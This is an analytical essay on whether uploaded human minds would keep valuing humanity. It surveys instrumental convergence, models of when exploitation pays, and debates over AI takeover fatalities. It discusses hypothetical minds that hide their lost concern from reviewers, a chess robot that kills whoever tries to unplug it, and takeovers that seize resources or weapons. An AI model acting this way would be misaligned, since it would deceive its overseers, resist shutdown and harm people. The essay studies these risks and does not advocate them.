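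That argument assumes that the upload would remember its old life vividly and value the memory. It might remember being human no better than we remember being newborn, or it might read its old diaries and find nothing worth keeping. But some adults treasure a childhood blanket that is no better than any other, and most people would rather their own mother lived than a stranger of equal merit. Such attachments might lead an augmented upload to protect its mother or even its home town, but they give less reason to expect it to protect the billions of people it has never met.

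A second comparison is with infants. A five-day-old baby is much less intelligent than an adult, but adults generally don't want babies to suffer. They care mildly about babies in the abstract and much more when they think about a particular one. Pessimists answer that evolution gave people a strong drive to protect babies but gave no mind a general drive to protect less intelligent ones. Even with that drive, many people choose not to have children. An upload would start with the same drive because it would have a copy of a human brain. Nobody knows whether the drive would survive augmentation, or whether unaugmented adults would trigger it.

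How likely an augmented upload would be to value unaugmented humans depends on how closely its new values are related to its old ones, which nobody knows. Pessimists argue that the chance must be tiny because an augmented mind might value almost anything, including protozoa, crystal lattices or empty space. This would follow if augmentation replaced the upload's values with others chosen at random, but augmentation starts with a mind that already cares about people. The pessimists' reasoning would also make it almost certain that the mind did not value its own survival, knowledge or any other particular thing.

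If an augmented mind's values would be incomprehensible to us, we cannot be confident about whether they would include concern for humanity. The most intelligent people alive might offer some clues, but they have human brains of ordinary size and had human childhoods, so we can learn little from them about a mind ten times as capable.

Tests and outside review would be weakest for uploads with augmented intelligence. A reviewer might not understand such an upload's reasons, and an upload that had stopped caring about humanity would be clever enough to hide it. An earlier, slightly less intelligent version of the upload might be a better judge than a biological human, and each version could check the next, starting with the original. But each would judge by its own standards, which might already have drifted.

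One response is to rely less on values. In a post reproduced in *Superintelligence 22*, Robin Hanson compares living alongside advanced robots to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree has few skills to sell and doesn't much mind what the locals want out of life, as long as they respect her property. Hanson would therefore put more effort into good shared laws than into giving robots the right values. He thinks humans could live comfortably among far more capable minds if those minds used the same laws to keep the peace among themselves.

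Such a law would still need enforcers, and if uploads were far more capable than everyone else, the enforcers would probably have to be uploads too. They would have a reason to protect their own property but might need another reason to keep protecting the pensioner's.

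## Indifference to humanity and using humanity

An upload that stopped caring about people might lose interest in them without ever exploiting them. These are different predictions, and they would look different to the people concerned. If a woman's upload became indifferent to her home town, it might stop answering letters and move its computers to wherever electricity was cheapest. If it wanted to use the town, it would stay in touch to get repairs, power or a favourable vote on the town council, and the townspeople might well like it more than an indifferent upload.

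An indifferent upload could leave, trade with people or ignore them. It would have no reason to harm people who had nothing it wanted and weren't in its way. But its wants could change, and if harming people became useful to it, the harm itself would give it no reason to hold back.

An uploaded mind trying to improve itself would keep wanting more resources. It would want computing power to think faster or run more trial copies of itself, and energy to run the computers. Until machines could do all the work, it would also need people to make chips and repair cooling systems. It would probably want data too. It could learn a lot about improving a human mind from other human minds, so it might want brain scans, or people to test its improvements on first.

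Most people both use others and care about them. The danger comes from a mind that uses people and gives their welfare no weight.

### When taking pays

For such a mind, the choice between trading and taking is a matter of cost. Let $T$ be the value of what the upload could take from people, $C$ the cost of taking it, and $G$ what it would gain by trading with them instead. Exploitation pays when

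$$T - C > G$$

The cost includes any fighting, damage and retaliation. If neither taking nor trading would make the upload better off, it leaves people alone. The amounts in the next two cases are invented.

An indifferent upload might run on its own solar panels in a desert, near a village with a few diesel generators and a river. The generators would be worth $1 million to the upload, but seizing and maintaining them would cost $3 million, and the villagers sell nothing it needs, so it leaves them alone. Later it builds more computers and needs water to cool them. The river would be worth $20 million to it. Buying the water from the villagers would cost $8 million, for a gain of $12 million. Taking the water would cost only $5 million in pumps and fences, for a gain of $15 million, so the upload takes it and the village's crops fail. The upload is still indifferent to the villagers, and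 would have pumped the river just as readily if no one had lived there. If the villagers could raise the cost of taking the water to $9 million, by going to court or damaging the pumps, the upload would gain only $11 million that way and would buy the water instead.

Suppose an upload wants to become as intelligent as possible. It buys chips from a city's factory, hires the city's engineers and pays volunteers for brain scans. After paying everyone, it gains $100 million a year. If it seized the factory and forced people to work, it would get chips, labour and data worth $150 million, but guarding the workers and replacing those who fled would cost $80 million. That would leave only $70 million, so it keeps trading. It may also pay for a hospital, since sick engineers make fewer chips. Then somebody invents robots that can run the factory, which cuts the cost of seizing it to $30 million.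 The upload would now gain $120 million by seizing the factory, more than it gains by trading. It would also have no reason to fund the hospital, because it would no longer need the engineers.

The villagers were safe as long as the upload wanted nothing they had, and the city was safe as long as the other upload needed its people. Neither upload's attitude changed. Bostrom (2012) similarly warns in *The Superintelligent Will* that an artificial agent that cooperates with people only to serve its goal will turn on them as soon as destroying them would serve that goal better.

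A stronger party can keep needing a weaker one for a long time. The forum essay *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* points out that people could wipe out bees if they thought it worth the trouble, but protect them because bees pollinate crops. But in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares notes that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car. The remaining horses are there because some people like having them around.

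The law of comparative advantage does not guarantee that the upload would keep trading with the engineers after the robots arrived. According to the law, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, so an economist might argue that the engineers would still have something to sell. In an example from *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI safety, one country makes both hot dogs and buns faster than its neighbour, but trading still cuts its working time from 26 hours to 25, and the neighbour's from 50 to 45. The law assumes, however, that both countries go on existing and keep what they own. It does not imply that people's work is worth more than their land, as Yudkowsky observes of the Europeans who settled the Americas. If an engineer's work brings the upload $20 a day, but the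 fields that feed her would bring $50 a day under solar panels, the upload would gain more by clearing the fields than by trading with her, unless clearing them costs more than the difference.

People might make it harder for uploads to take resources from them. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin argues that humans would fight back against an AI takeover rather than die passively as industry expanded around them. He therefore expects such a takeover to cause either relatively few deaths or extinction. Resistance could similarly deter a hostile or indifferent upload that expected heavy losses, but it could give one that expected to win a reason to disable people before taking anything. Laws and markets can also make it harder to take resources from people, and a danger that threatened both uploads and people would give them more reason to cooperate.

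### Why most goals favour acquiring resources

The self-improving upload in the second case wanted intelligence, but it might have behaved much the same with a different goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to develop certain drives, including one to improve themselves. He develops the argument in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) with a robot that wants only to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot has a reason to break into computers, because it needs computing power to choose its moves, and to rob banks, because it could use the money to buy chess books and hire tutors. It also has a reason to improve its own search methods early, because an improvement takes effort only once and helps in every later game.

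Bostrom uses the term *instrumental convergence* to mean that agents with very different terminal goals are likely to pursue some of the same instrumental goals, because these help achieve almost any terminal goal. His list includes survival, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

The argument holds even if the upload isn't greedy. The woman who sends money to flood victims would like more money so she could shelter more families, and her upload might buy power stations for the same reason.

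Omohundro describes the drives as tendencies that will be ["present unless explicitly counteracted"]. Nothing counteracts them in the chess robot, which would kill a person who kept trying to unplug it, because its goal gives murder no negative weight. Ordinary people also want money and safety, but a conscience restrains them. Omohundro compares the robot to a paranoid sociopath fixated on chess. He cites an estimate that sociopaths make up 4% of the population, so some faithful copies of human minds would lack that restraint.

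An agent may also find that more resources or intelligence aren't worth what it takes to get them. Bostrom points out that someone with reliable expert advice may have little need to be clever, and that learning takes time and effort. He mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Likewise, an agent without cheap technology may find that expansion isn't worth the expense. Early uploads might be in that position. At the prices in the 2026 memo on brain emulation, an upload would pay between $175 million and $700 million for a year awake. But high prices could make an upload more desperate for resources as well as less able to get them, because it would need a great deal of money just to survive.

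The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questions the thesis itself. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he uses decision theory to ask how an agent would behave if its desires were chosen at random. He finds that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping the desires it has. But he does not think random desires would make it more likely than not to gather resources or make itself cleverer. A critic replies that his models leave out the choices that matter, which are those that put an agent in a better position to get what it wants later. This dispute has less bearing on uploads, because they would start with human desires rather than random ones, and most people would accept more money if they had to give up nothing for it.

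### Palaces and other human wants

Some human wants are satiable, meaning that a person can have enough. A thirsty man stops wanting water after a few glasses. An upload could satisfy many such wants with few resources, since simulating a banquet need not take much more computation than simulating toast. If all its wants were like that, it would take what it needed and have no use for the rest of the planet.

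But people usually acquire far more than they need to stay alive, partly for comfort, as Bostrom notes, and largely for status, friends, mates and influence. He also rejects the idea that a superintelligence with no social rivals would settle for enough computers to run its mind and a virtual world. More computers would let it think faster, last longer or create other minds, and spare materials would let it build backups and defences. Even an agent that wanted only to make 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there were really 32.

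A wish for safety could have the same effect on an upload. It could store a second backup, put a third on the Moon and build a wall around each. Each precaution would help a little less than the last, but it would still help. Living people generally stop checking the locks because they get bored or tired. An upload of such a person would get bored too, but it could leave the checking to software that would keep running. Yudkowsky makes the related point that the laziest thing a very lazy person could do might be to build servants who were not lazy.

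Status is harder to satisfy, because it depends on what others have. If every upload got a bigger palace, nobody's rank would rise.

In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley argues that virtual dictators would not be harmless, because they would want more than virtual palaces, food and servants. They would also want power, security, the admiration of their near-equals, the ability to make other people behave as they think right, and real palaces for relatives who were still biological. To get all this, they would have to impose their will on other people's worlds, both virtual and real. Dearnaley adds that dictators almost never retire, however fine their houses, because they have made too many enemies to give up power safely. He has wondered whether the world would be better if someone offered them an upmarket version of witness protection.

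Dictators are a poor guide to people in general, because someone content with one palace is less likely to fight for control of a country. Many ordinary people stop working as soon as they can afford to. Fear of old enemies would also trap an upload only after it had mistreated people. But the modesty of ordinary people is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Yudkowsky argues, a man who appears to have no wish to run the world has never had the chance to refuse it. An upload that could copy itself and think quickly might be among the first to have that chance.

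An uploaded ruler who wants admiration has a reason to keep people alive, unless simulated admirers would do just as well. Being used this way could be worse for people than indifference, because an upload that craved their praise might punish them for withholding it, while an indifferent one wouldn't care what they thought of it.

Unselfish wants can be insatiable too. In the published conversation *What will happen to humanity after we upload our brains?*, Annalee Newitz and George Dvorsky disagree about whether uploads would limit themselves. Dvorsky expects an uploaded civilisation to have an "insatiable need for computational power" and to turn more and more matter into computers. Newitz objects that an ethical upload would restrict its own growth rather than consume stars that keep other beings alive. Dvorsky answers that its ethics might require growth if it had concluded that nothing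 mattered more than creating as many worthwhile lives as possible, though he allows that it might still leave some planets and civilisations intact. An upload with that goal could take humanity's resources out of concern for others who did not yet exist.

### How much a little concern buys

A simple model can show why it matters whether an upload's wants can be fully satisfied. The numbers are only illustrative. One upload controls $R$ units of resources, where one unit is what all of humanity needs. It gives $x$ units to humanity and keeps the rest. It weights humanity's benefit by $b = 0.001$ and its own by $1 - b$, so its own benefit counts 999 times as much.

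Suppose first that benefits are logarithmic, both for the upload and for humanity. Each doubling of resources then brings the same benefit, so an extra unit means a lot to someone with two units and very little to someone with a million. The upload chooses $x$ to make this total as large as possible:

$$(1-b)\ln(R-x) + b\ln x$$

It should keep giving until the last bit it gives away would do equal good, by its own weighting, on either side:

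$$\frac{1-b}{R-x} = \frac{b}{x}$$

The solution is $x = bR$. If $R$ is a million, an upload that hardly cares about humanity gives it 1,000 units, a thousand times what it needs.

Now suppose that humanity's benefit is still logarithmic but the upload's own benefit is linear, so that its millionth unit is worth as much to it as its first. The total becomes

$$(1-b)(R-x) + b\ln x$$

Each unit it gives away now lowers its utility by $1-b$, however rich it is. It stops giving when $b/x = 1-b$, so $x = b/(1-b)$, or about 0.001 units. Humanity would get about a thousandth of what it needs, and almost everyone would die. The amount given does not depend on $R$, so a richer upload would give no more.

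| Total resources, in units of humanity's needs | Given to humanity if the upload's own benefit is logarithmic | Given to humanity if the upload's own benefit is linear |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | about 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 1 | about 0.001 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | about 0.001 |

The upload's concern for humanity is equally slight in every case. Humanity does well only if the upload's own wants weaken as it gets richer and the upload is rich enough to begin with. With only 10 units of resources, even the upload with logarithmic utility would leave humanity with a hundredth of what it needs.

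If the upload's want is logarithmic, each extra unit matters less to it, but it always wants more. If it instead had no use for more than 100 units, even slight concern for humanity would lead it to give away the rest. An upload with no concern for humanity would give nothing in either case, though in the second it might leave the rest unclaimed.

The linear result also depends on how the upload compares its own gains with humanity's. In the formula, each unit it keeps has a fixed value. If it instead measured its gains as a share of everything it controlled, one unit in a million would seem trivial, and the same weight of 0.001 would lead it to give humanity about 1,001 units, even though its own benefit was still linear. Saying that an upload would "care a little" could mean that it would give up a small fixed amount or a small share of its wealth, and the difference could decide whether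 anyone survived.

People's desires for food and comfort are closer to the logarithmic case. A wish to create as many happy minds as possible is closer to the linear one, since the billionth happy mind might seem as valuable as the first.

### Would slight kindness be enough?

AI safety researchers have debated whether a powerful mind with only a trace of kindness would spare humanity. Their debate was about artificial intelligence, but some of the arguments also apply to uploads.

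Soares argues that a superintelligent AI that was indifferent to humanity would kill everyone. He says it would take Earth's energy as long as doing so yielded more energy than it used. Some people hope that it would mine asteroids instead, since space contains far more energy than Earth's plants and animals do, but Soares replies that it could do both. It might also surround the Sun with solar collectors, which would freeze Earth, and it would have a reason to eliminate people who might build a rival AI.

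Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected in a reply to Soares's post that an AI would gain very little from killing everyone. He guesses that it would add between a billionth and a trillionth to the AI's resources, so even a very weak preference for keeping people alive would outweigh the gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he points out that most societies would spend much more than that on many things, including saving people they mostly don't care about. He still thinks an AI takeover could well kill billions, but for other reasons. For example, AIs at war with one another might take resources from people to win, or a weak AI might kill people because it couldn't control them any other way.

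Yudkowsky argues against the hope that a mind with vast resources would spare Earth merely because doing so would use few of them. Earth receives about 0.000000045% of the Sun's light. The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be $77, and he does not give $77 to everyone who might like it. He could easily afford the gift, but he would have to want to make it. This argument counts against anyone who expects Earth to be spared only because the solar system is so large, but not against Christiano, who thinks an AI might well have some wish to spare it.

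Soares also doubts that an AI's slight concern for humans would protect the people now alive. He thinks it might care about something like humans and replace us with an improved version. He compares it to people who want to preserve nature but would redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals. An upload seems less likely to replace us, at least before augmentation, because it would remember being a biological human and presumably would not have wanted to be replaced.

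The most detailed estimates come from Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, who calls them low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and would use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. He puts the chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to spare people at about 85%. He gives about a 70% chance that such a motive would exist and be enough to stop industrial expansion from killing most people. If misaligned AIs take over, he expects about half of humanity to die, including deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that wanted to kill people, with a 25% chance of extinction. One commenter put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10% to 15%.

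Greenblatt leaves out cases in which emulated minds hold much of the power, so none of these percentages applies to uploads. The main disagreement, over whether an AI would have any kindness, is also less important for uploads because they would start with a person's kindness. Someone who earns $50,000 a year and gives $5 to disaster relief has given a ten-thousandth of her income, which is 100,000 times the share that Greenblatt thinks would be needed.

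His reasons why small motives might fail also apply to uploads. One is impatience, because a month's delay would feel like five months to an upload running at five times human speed. Another is a race, in which an upload that stopped to protect people might lose everything to one that did not. He also mentions neglect, since people and organisations are bad at carrying out small, easy intentions that have little to do with their main work. An AI might be better at this than people are, but an upload would begin with human habits, such as putting off a monthly donation for years.

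An upload might also choose a way to be kind that takes fewer resources. Greenblatt suggests that an AI could keep people alive as uploads with perhaps a trillionth of its resources, far less than it would need to preserve Earth. He counts this as death if the people would object even after thinking it over. An upload happy with its own new life might find it hard to believe that they would still object.

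These tiny fractions assume a mind that could use the resources of other stars. An early upload that shared a power grid with a town would have far less to spare. It might be unwilling to give up a large share of its resources even if it would give up a tiny one, just as a person who gives a ten-thousandth of her income to strangers might not give half.

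## Shared interests in avoiding existential disasters

An upload that cared about nobody else could still want to prevent a nuclear war, because a missile could destroy the building it runs in. If the same disasters threatened uploads and biological humans, uploads might protect everyone while trying only to protect themselves, and it would then matter less whether they stayed kind.

Until the first upload exists, which may take a long time, people who hope to be uploaded have the same stake in avoiding disasters as everyone else. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, reports that emulations will probably arrive in the distant future or after AI with general human-level abilities, if they ever arrive. A catastrophe before then could prevent anyone from making them.

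### Which disasters threaten uploads

Early uploads would run in data centres on Earth and rely on people for repairs. They would face many of the same dangers as biological humans, though not always for the same reasons.

| Disaster | Does it threaten biological humans? | Does it threaten uploads directly? | Does it threaten uploads through the people who maintain their hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|
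| Large asteroid impact | Yes, through the blast and failed harvests | Yes, if it destroys their computers or power supply | Yes, if technicians starve |
| Nuclear war | Yes, through blast, fallout and famine | Yes, since data centres and power stations could be targets | Yes, if technicians die or flee |
| Engineered pandemic | Yes | No | Yes, if technicians fall ill |
| Collapse of the power grid or chip supply | A long blackout could kill many people, but a chip shortage would mostly cause hardship | Yes, at once in a blackout and over years in a chip shortage | Yes, if repair crews cannot travel or find parts |
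| Hostile AI | Yes | Yes, since it could seize their computers, or delete or rewrite them | Yes, if it kills or controls technicians |

A virus that infects people cannot infect software, so a purely selfish upload would fear a pandemic only because it might lose its technicians. A blackout would be worse for the upload than for most people, because an upload could not think at all without electricity. Humans lived without electricity for most of history, although a modern city could not feed itself for long without it.

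A blackout would not necessarily kill an upload, however. If its stored data survived, someone could restart it, and the blackout would seem to it like a night's sleep. But somebody would have to want to restart it and have enough working chips to do so before the storage decayed. A selfish upload would therefore want some technically capable people to survive almost any disaster, though it would not need everyone to survive.

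The first uploads might depend on a large part of the world economy. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives a central estimate of 20,000 high-end chips per upload and projects that the world will have about 40 million such chips at the end of 2026, enough to run only 2,000 uploads. Electricity could be just as scarce. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, simulated 100,000 possible routes to the first emulation. In most of the successful ones, the emulation used significantly more energy than a living brain, and in some it used more than the world's electricity production at the time he was writing. An upload that needed that much electricity could hardly survive the collapse of the civilisation supplying it.

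### How the overlap shrinks

Uploads would need less from their surroundings than biological humans do. In *An Ecosystem for Emulated Minds*, Ulrich lists their needs as electricity, materials for hardware, a way to send signals, and temperatures and pressures that won't melt or crush a computer chip. Uploads would not need air, food or water, and could survive in the vacuum of space.

If robots learned to repair the uploads' computers and then to make the chips, a pandemic would no longer threaten the uploads. If the uploads also moved some computers and solar panels to the Moon, they could survive an asteroid impact or a nuclear war on Earth. Hostile AI would probably remain a danger the longest, because it could send its own robots to the Moon or attack through the uploads' communication link with Earth.

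In a forum comment, John Smart argues that existential risks would become negligible once people had stored their minds in many places, on and off Earth. At most, this would protect the stored minds, and it would not help anyone who had declined to be scanned. Smart may be too optimistic even about uploads, since backups running the same software would share its security flaws, and one malicious program might destroy them all.

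Ulrich hopes that uploads would mine asteroids and build solar arrays instead of damaging Earth's environment. He also mentions Joe Strout, another writer on uploading, who suggested that uploads could maintain sealed habitats for biological humans if Earth became too hot or contaminated. Self-sufficient uploads would do this only if they cared about the people inside or wanted something from them.

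Nobody knows how long uploads would need human help. In 56% of Sandberg's scenarios, powerful enough computers were the last requirement to arrive. The first uploads would then be expensive, and emulations of smaller animals would give society plenty of warning. In 35%, the last requirement was an understanding of how to turn a brain scan into a working emulation. By then, computers might be powerful and efficient enough to run large numbers of uploads soon after the breakthrough, on very little electricity, and those uploads might need people only briefly. Sandberg warns that these percentages depend heavily on his model, and that many of its inputs were his own guesses.

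### What an ageless mind stands to gain

Uploads might have a stronger selfish reason than living people to prevent disasters, because they would have more years to lose. Suppose that a disaster is the only thing that can kill an upload, and that it has the same chance $p$ of dying in one each year. Its expected remaining life is then

$$\frac{1}{p}$$

With a yearly risk of 0.2%, the upload can expect to live 500 years. If the risk falls to 0.1%, it can expect to live 1,000 years.

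Now consider a woman who will die of old age in $T = 40$ years unless a disaster kills her first. Her expected remaining life is

$$\frac{1 - e^{-pT}}{p}$$

This is 38.4 years at the higher risk and 39.2 years at the lower one. She gains about 0.8 years, so the upload gains roughly 650 times as much.

The comparison changes if they care less about the distant future than the near future. Economists often represent this by discounting, which gives each year a little less weight than the one before. At a rate of 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as a year now. To include a discount rate $r$, we replace $p$ with $p + r$ in both formulas. The upload's expected life is then worth 31.3 discounted years at the higher risk and 32.3 at the lower one, a gain of about one discounted year, which is less than three times the woman's gain.

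The upload may also face dangers unrelated to disasters, such as its owner going bankrupt or someone deleting it by mistake. The table includes an upload that faces a 1% yearly risk of dying in such ways, in addition to the risk of disaster.

| Who benefits when the yearly risk of disaster falls from 0.2% to 0.1% | Gain without discounting | Gain with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Upload that only a disaster can kill | 500 years | 1.0 year |
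| Upload with a 1% yearly risk from other causes | 7.6 years | 0.6 years |
| Woman with 40 years left | 0.8 years | 0.4 years |

An upload's speed matters too. If an upload ran at five times human speed and discounted by 3% for each year it experienced, the disaster would seem further away. Halving the risk would then be worth only about two and a half months of its experience.

A faithful copy of an impatient person would at first be just as impatient. But people may be impatient partly because they expect to die, so an upload that no longer expected to die of old age might learn to plan further ahead. We cannot tell from the arithmetic whether it would. The arithmetic also includes only selfish reasons. The woman might work harder to prevent a pandemic than an ageless upload would, because she has grandchildren.

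Even a patient upload might leave the work to others, because it would be just as safe if someone else paid to prevent a war. If its own contribution achieved only a thousandth of the reduction in risk, it would gain three months of undiscounted expected life, which might still be worth a large donation. Discounting at 3% would reduce that gain to about nine hours.

### One danger, several remedies

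Uploads could protect themselves from a disaster without preventing it. Suppose an upload puts backups, and the machines needed to run them, so far from Earth that only one disaster in a hundred could destroy them all. Its yearly risk of dying in a disaster falls from 0.2% to 0.002%. If it discounts future years at 3% a year, then helping biological humans halve the number of disasters would add about four days to its discounted life expectancy. The backups would not make disasters any less likely for people on Earth.

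A very patient upload might still help reduce the remaining risk. If it did not discount the future and faced no other dangers, halving that risk would raise its expected life from 50,000 years to 100,000. But it could also build even more distant backups.

In a pandemic, most people would want vaccines for everyone. A selfish upload might want only to seal its technicians inside the data centre with several years' supply of food. This would be much cheaper than protecting eight billion people and would give the technicians a better chance of surviving than their neighbours. The upload might even oppose sharing the vaccine if supplies were short.

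Uploads and biological humans could disagree even more sharply about how to respond to hostile AI. Frightened governments might shut down the largest data centres and stop making advanced chips. If uploads ran on the same chips, the shutdown would protect biological humans from the AI but also stop the uploads' minds. The uploads would probably prefer rules about which programs the chips could run, but biological humans might not trust them to write those rules.

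Uploads might see the risk of nuclear war as coming from armed humans. An upload could try to persuade governments to disarm, or it could take control of their weapons by force if it expected to lose less that way than by negotiating. Governments that suspected such a plan would have a reason to bomb the data centres first. Either side could therefore start a war out of fear of the other, even though both would want to avoid one.

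An upload's fear of war would also depend on what it counted as its own death. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other in a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. Uploads that each cared about their own survival would see this as a 90% chance of death. But what Shulman calls a superorganism, a group of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims, could replace its losses from the survivors once it had built new hardware. It would regard losing most of its members as no worse than the deletions it carried out every day.

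In this example, selfish uploads would be safer neighbours than uploads that were unselfish towards their own group, because the selfish ones would be afraid to attack. The members of the superorganism would accept losses that might deter any human army. But a selfish upload might also be less afraid if it had a recent backup and thought of being restored from it as survival.

The same copies could also help keep the peace. Shulman suggests that two nations that distrust each other could enforce a treaty by sending out joint teams of inspectors copied from both sides. The inspectors would run inside a program whose code everyone could read, and could send only short, public messages. The nations could regularly restore each inspector to an earlier saved state so that, unlike a biological inspector, it would forget any military secrets it had seen and could not bring them home. Such teams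 might be able to search a country for banned weapons without helping anyone attack it.

But a government could use copied police officers to watch every resident and make a dictatorship permanent. Shulman counts permanent totalitarianism as an existential risk in itself. Whether biological humans should welcome the inspectors would therefore depend on who controlled them afterwards.

### Whether emulation would add to the danger

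In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) ask whether the arrival of emulation could be catastrophic. They conclude that the danger probably depends on the order in which researchers make the necessary discoveries. They think emulation would generally be safer if it arrived sooner, while computers were still slow, because it would then change society more gradually. They suggest, with less confidence, that it may also be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since this could lead to a larger initial population of emulations.

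Their advice to hurry fits Sandberg's simulations, in which a late breakthrough could let a vast number of uploads start running almost at once. But an early upload would be safe only if it were a good copy, and hurried engineers might be less likely to notice that they had damaged its concern for others.

Eckersley and Sandberg also emphasise computer security. They think emulation would be comparatively safe if people could enforce property rights over computing time, but could destabilise world politics if computing time were easy to steal. A thief could use stolen computing time to run more copies of an ally, while the uploads who lost it slowed down or stopped. Better security would also help biological humans, whose banks and hospitals rely on computers.

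Eckersley and Sandberg expect open research and open software to make emulation safer if the computers running emulations can be kept secure, but think openness may make it more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively favour openness because there are some arguments that good security is possible.

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) considers the treatment of emulated animals and people and the technology's wider effects. According to the publisher's summary, *Can software suffer?* (2014), he notes that early work on the economics of emulation suggests it could be "a massively disruptive force". He also discusses whether emulations could contribute directly to the extinction of humanity and all other life descended from life on Earth. According to the summary, he also mentions philosophical zombies, beings that behave like people but feel nothing.

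People disagree about what an existential disaster would destroy, so it matters whether uploads would be zombies, which act like people but feel nothing. If biological humans died out but conscious uploads flourished, some people would say humanity had survived in a new form. If the uploads felt nothing, far fewer would say so. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* treats this outcome as the biggest risk of uploading. The forum essay *P-zombie universe* describes digital minds defeating humans in a conflict over resources, which it calls "malicious extinction". An upload that felt nothing could still act to preserve itself, so it might work hard to prevent a disaster that ended all uploads but do nothing about one that ended all conscious life.

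Some opponents of emulation research are less afraid of the finished upload than of the work needed to make it. They accept that a faithful human upload would start with roughly human values, could make itself more intelligent, and might then find a way to stop AI from killing everyone. They acknowledge that it would be extremely powerful and cut off from humanity, but they would probably take that risk because they think AI is otherwise likely to wipe us out.

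They object that researchers would have to pass through many stages of partial success. Long before anyone could copy a whole person, laboratories would know how to reproduce some of the processes that make human brains intelligent. AI companies could put those processes into their own systems without copying whatever makes people care about each other. On this view, solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be very good for humanity, but solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of them would be harmful. A project that made any progress would be far more likely to stop in that range than to finish.

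Engineers might try to create an upload sooner by training a computer to fill in the parts of the brain they did not understand. The opponents think this would make the upload less safe, because it might behave like the copied person for 30 seconds but learn in ways no human does and gradually become a different kind of mind. Secrecy might not solve the problem either, because a project large enough to copy a brain would employ many people who could later take their knowledge elsewhere.

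The memo on emulation and AI suggests that the harm would be small. It estimates that spending an extra $100 million on emulation before human-level AI arrived would speed up AI by only about a day, because neuroscience contributes little to AI progress and $100 million is a small part of neuroscience spending. The opponents also doubt that AI has borrowed much from brain research so far, but they think this is because brain research has not got very far, and they expect the danger to grow as a project nears success. The memo and the opponents could both be right if most projects never get that close.

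According to the memo, an upload is also unlikely to arrive in time to help. Building a human upload would probably take at least a year even after human-level AI arrives, so governments would probably have to pause AI development in the meantime. The memo puts the chance of a world with both useful emulations and such a pause at 1%. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon suggests that emulations may help people build safe AI but would not be a stable end point.

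An upload that arrived in time could try to stop hostile AI for purely selfish reasons, since the AI might delete it. To succeed, it might need the power to inspect or switch off every large computer on Earth. Biological humans would be safer from AI, but they would depend on how the upload used that power.

Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, think that a superintelligent upload would probably turn against its makers eventually because it would never die. This would follow if its chance of turning malicious stayed the same every year. At 0.1% a year, the total chance would reach 63% after a thousand years. But if the upload became steadier with age, so that the yearly chance halved every century, the total would never rise much above 18%.

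## Competition among uploads, and whose welfare they would count

A population of billions of uploads could change its overall attitude to humanity even if each upload kept its character for centuries. The kinds of upload that made the most copies of themselves would come to outnumber the rest.

### Wages that fall to running costs

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes an economy in which emulations, or "ems", have become cheap. An employer could train one em for a job and copy it a million times. Ems would take most jobs from biological humans, and the world economy might double every few weeks. In an interview with Fitch in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson says he assumes that there is little regulation and that people can copy, erase, speed up or slow down ems but can hardly modify them.

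He told Gizmodo how supply and demand would set the wage $w$ for each type of job:

$$w = h + \frac{T}{n} + p$$

Here $h$ is the cost of renting and running the hardware, $T$ is the cost of training an em for the job, and $n$ is the number of trained copies that share that cost. The last term, $p$, is the extra pay needed to get two productive ems to compete for the work.

Suppose that hardware for an em lawyer costs $1,000 a year, a million copies split a $1 million training cost at $1 each, and the extra pay is $9. The first-year wage is then $1,010. If law firms were paying $50,000, anyone with a willing em could profit by making another copy and offering it for less, and the wage would fall to $1,010. A biological lawyer could not live on that. These figures are invented. At the 2026 memo's estimate of at least $20,000 an hour to run one upload, few firms would hire an em, so Hanson's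 model applies only once computing costs have fallen enormously.

A commenter on Econlib (2016) asked why anyone would want so many ems. Sexual desire made farming populations grow until most people were poor, but ems have no comparable urge to copy themselves. However, competition would require only a few people willing to be copied. A commenter in *Superintelligence 18*, another session of the reading group on Bostrom's book, thinks some would agree with almost no assurances about what would happen to their copies. The obvious candidates are egoists who do not identify with their copies.

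### Which motives would spread

If such egoists supplied most of the workforce, most uploads would descend from people who hadn't minded sending their own copies into hard work and bare subsistence. Such people might not worry much about strangers either. But someone kinder might also agree to be copied if she thought the copies would find their lives worth living.

The choice of people matters because there might be so few of them. Hanson told Fitch that a few hundred human types could supply most of the world's labour. Facts about the average person would then be a poor guide to the average upload. For example, if 4% of people are sociopaths, we should expect about 12 among 300 people chosen at random. If one of those 12 were the best programmer, his copies might make up a tenth of the population. However, it would be easier to check the characters of 300 people than of eight billion.

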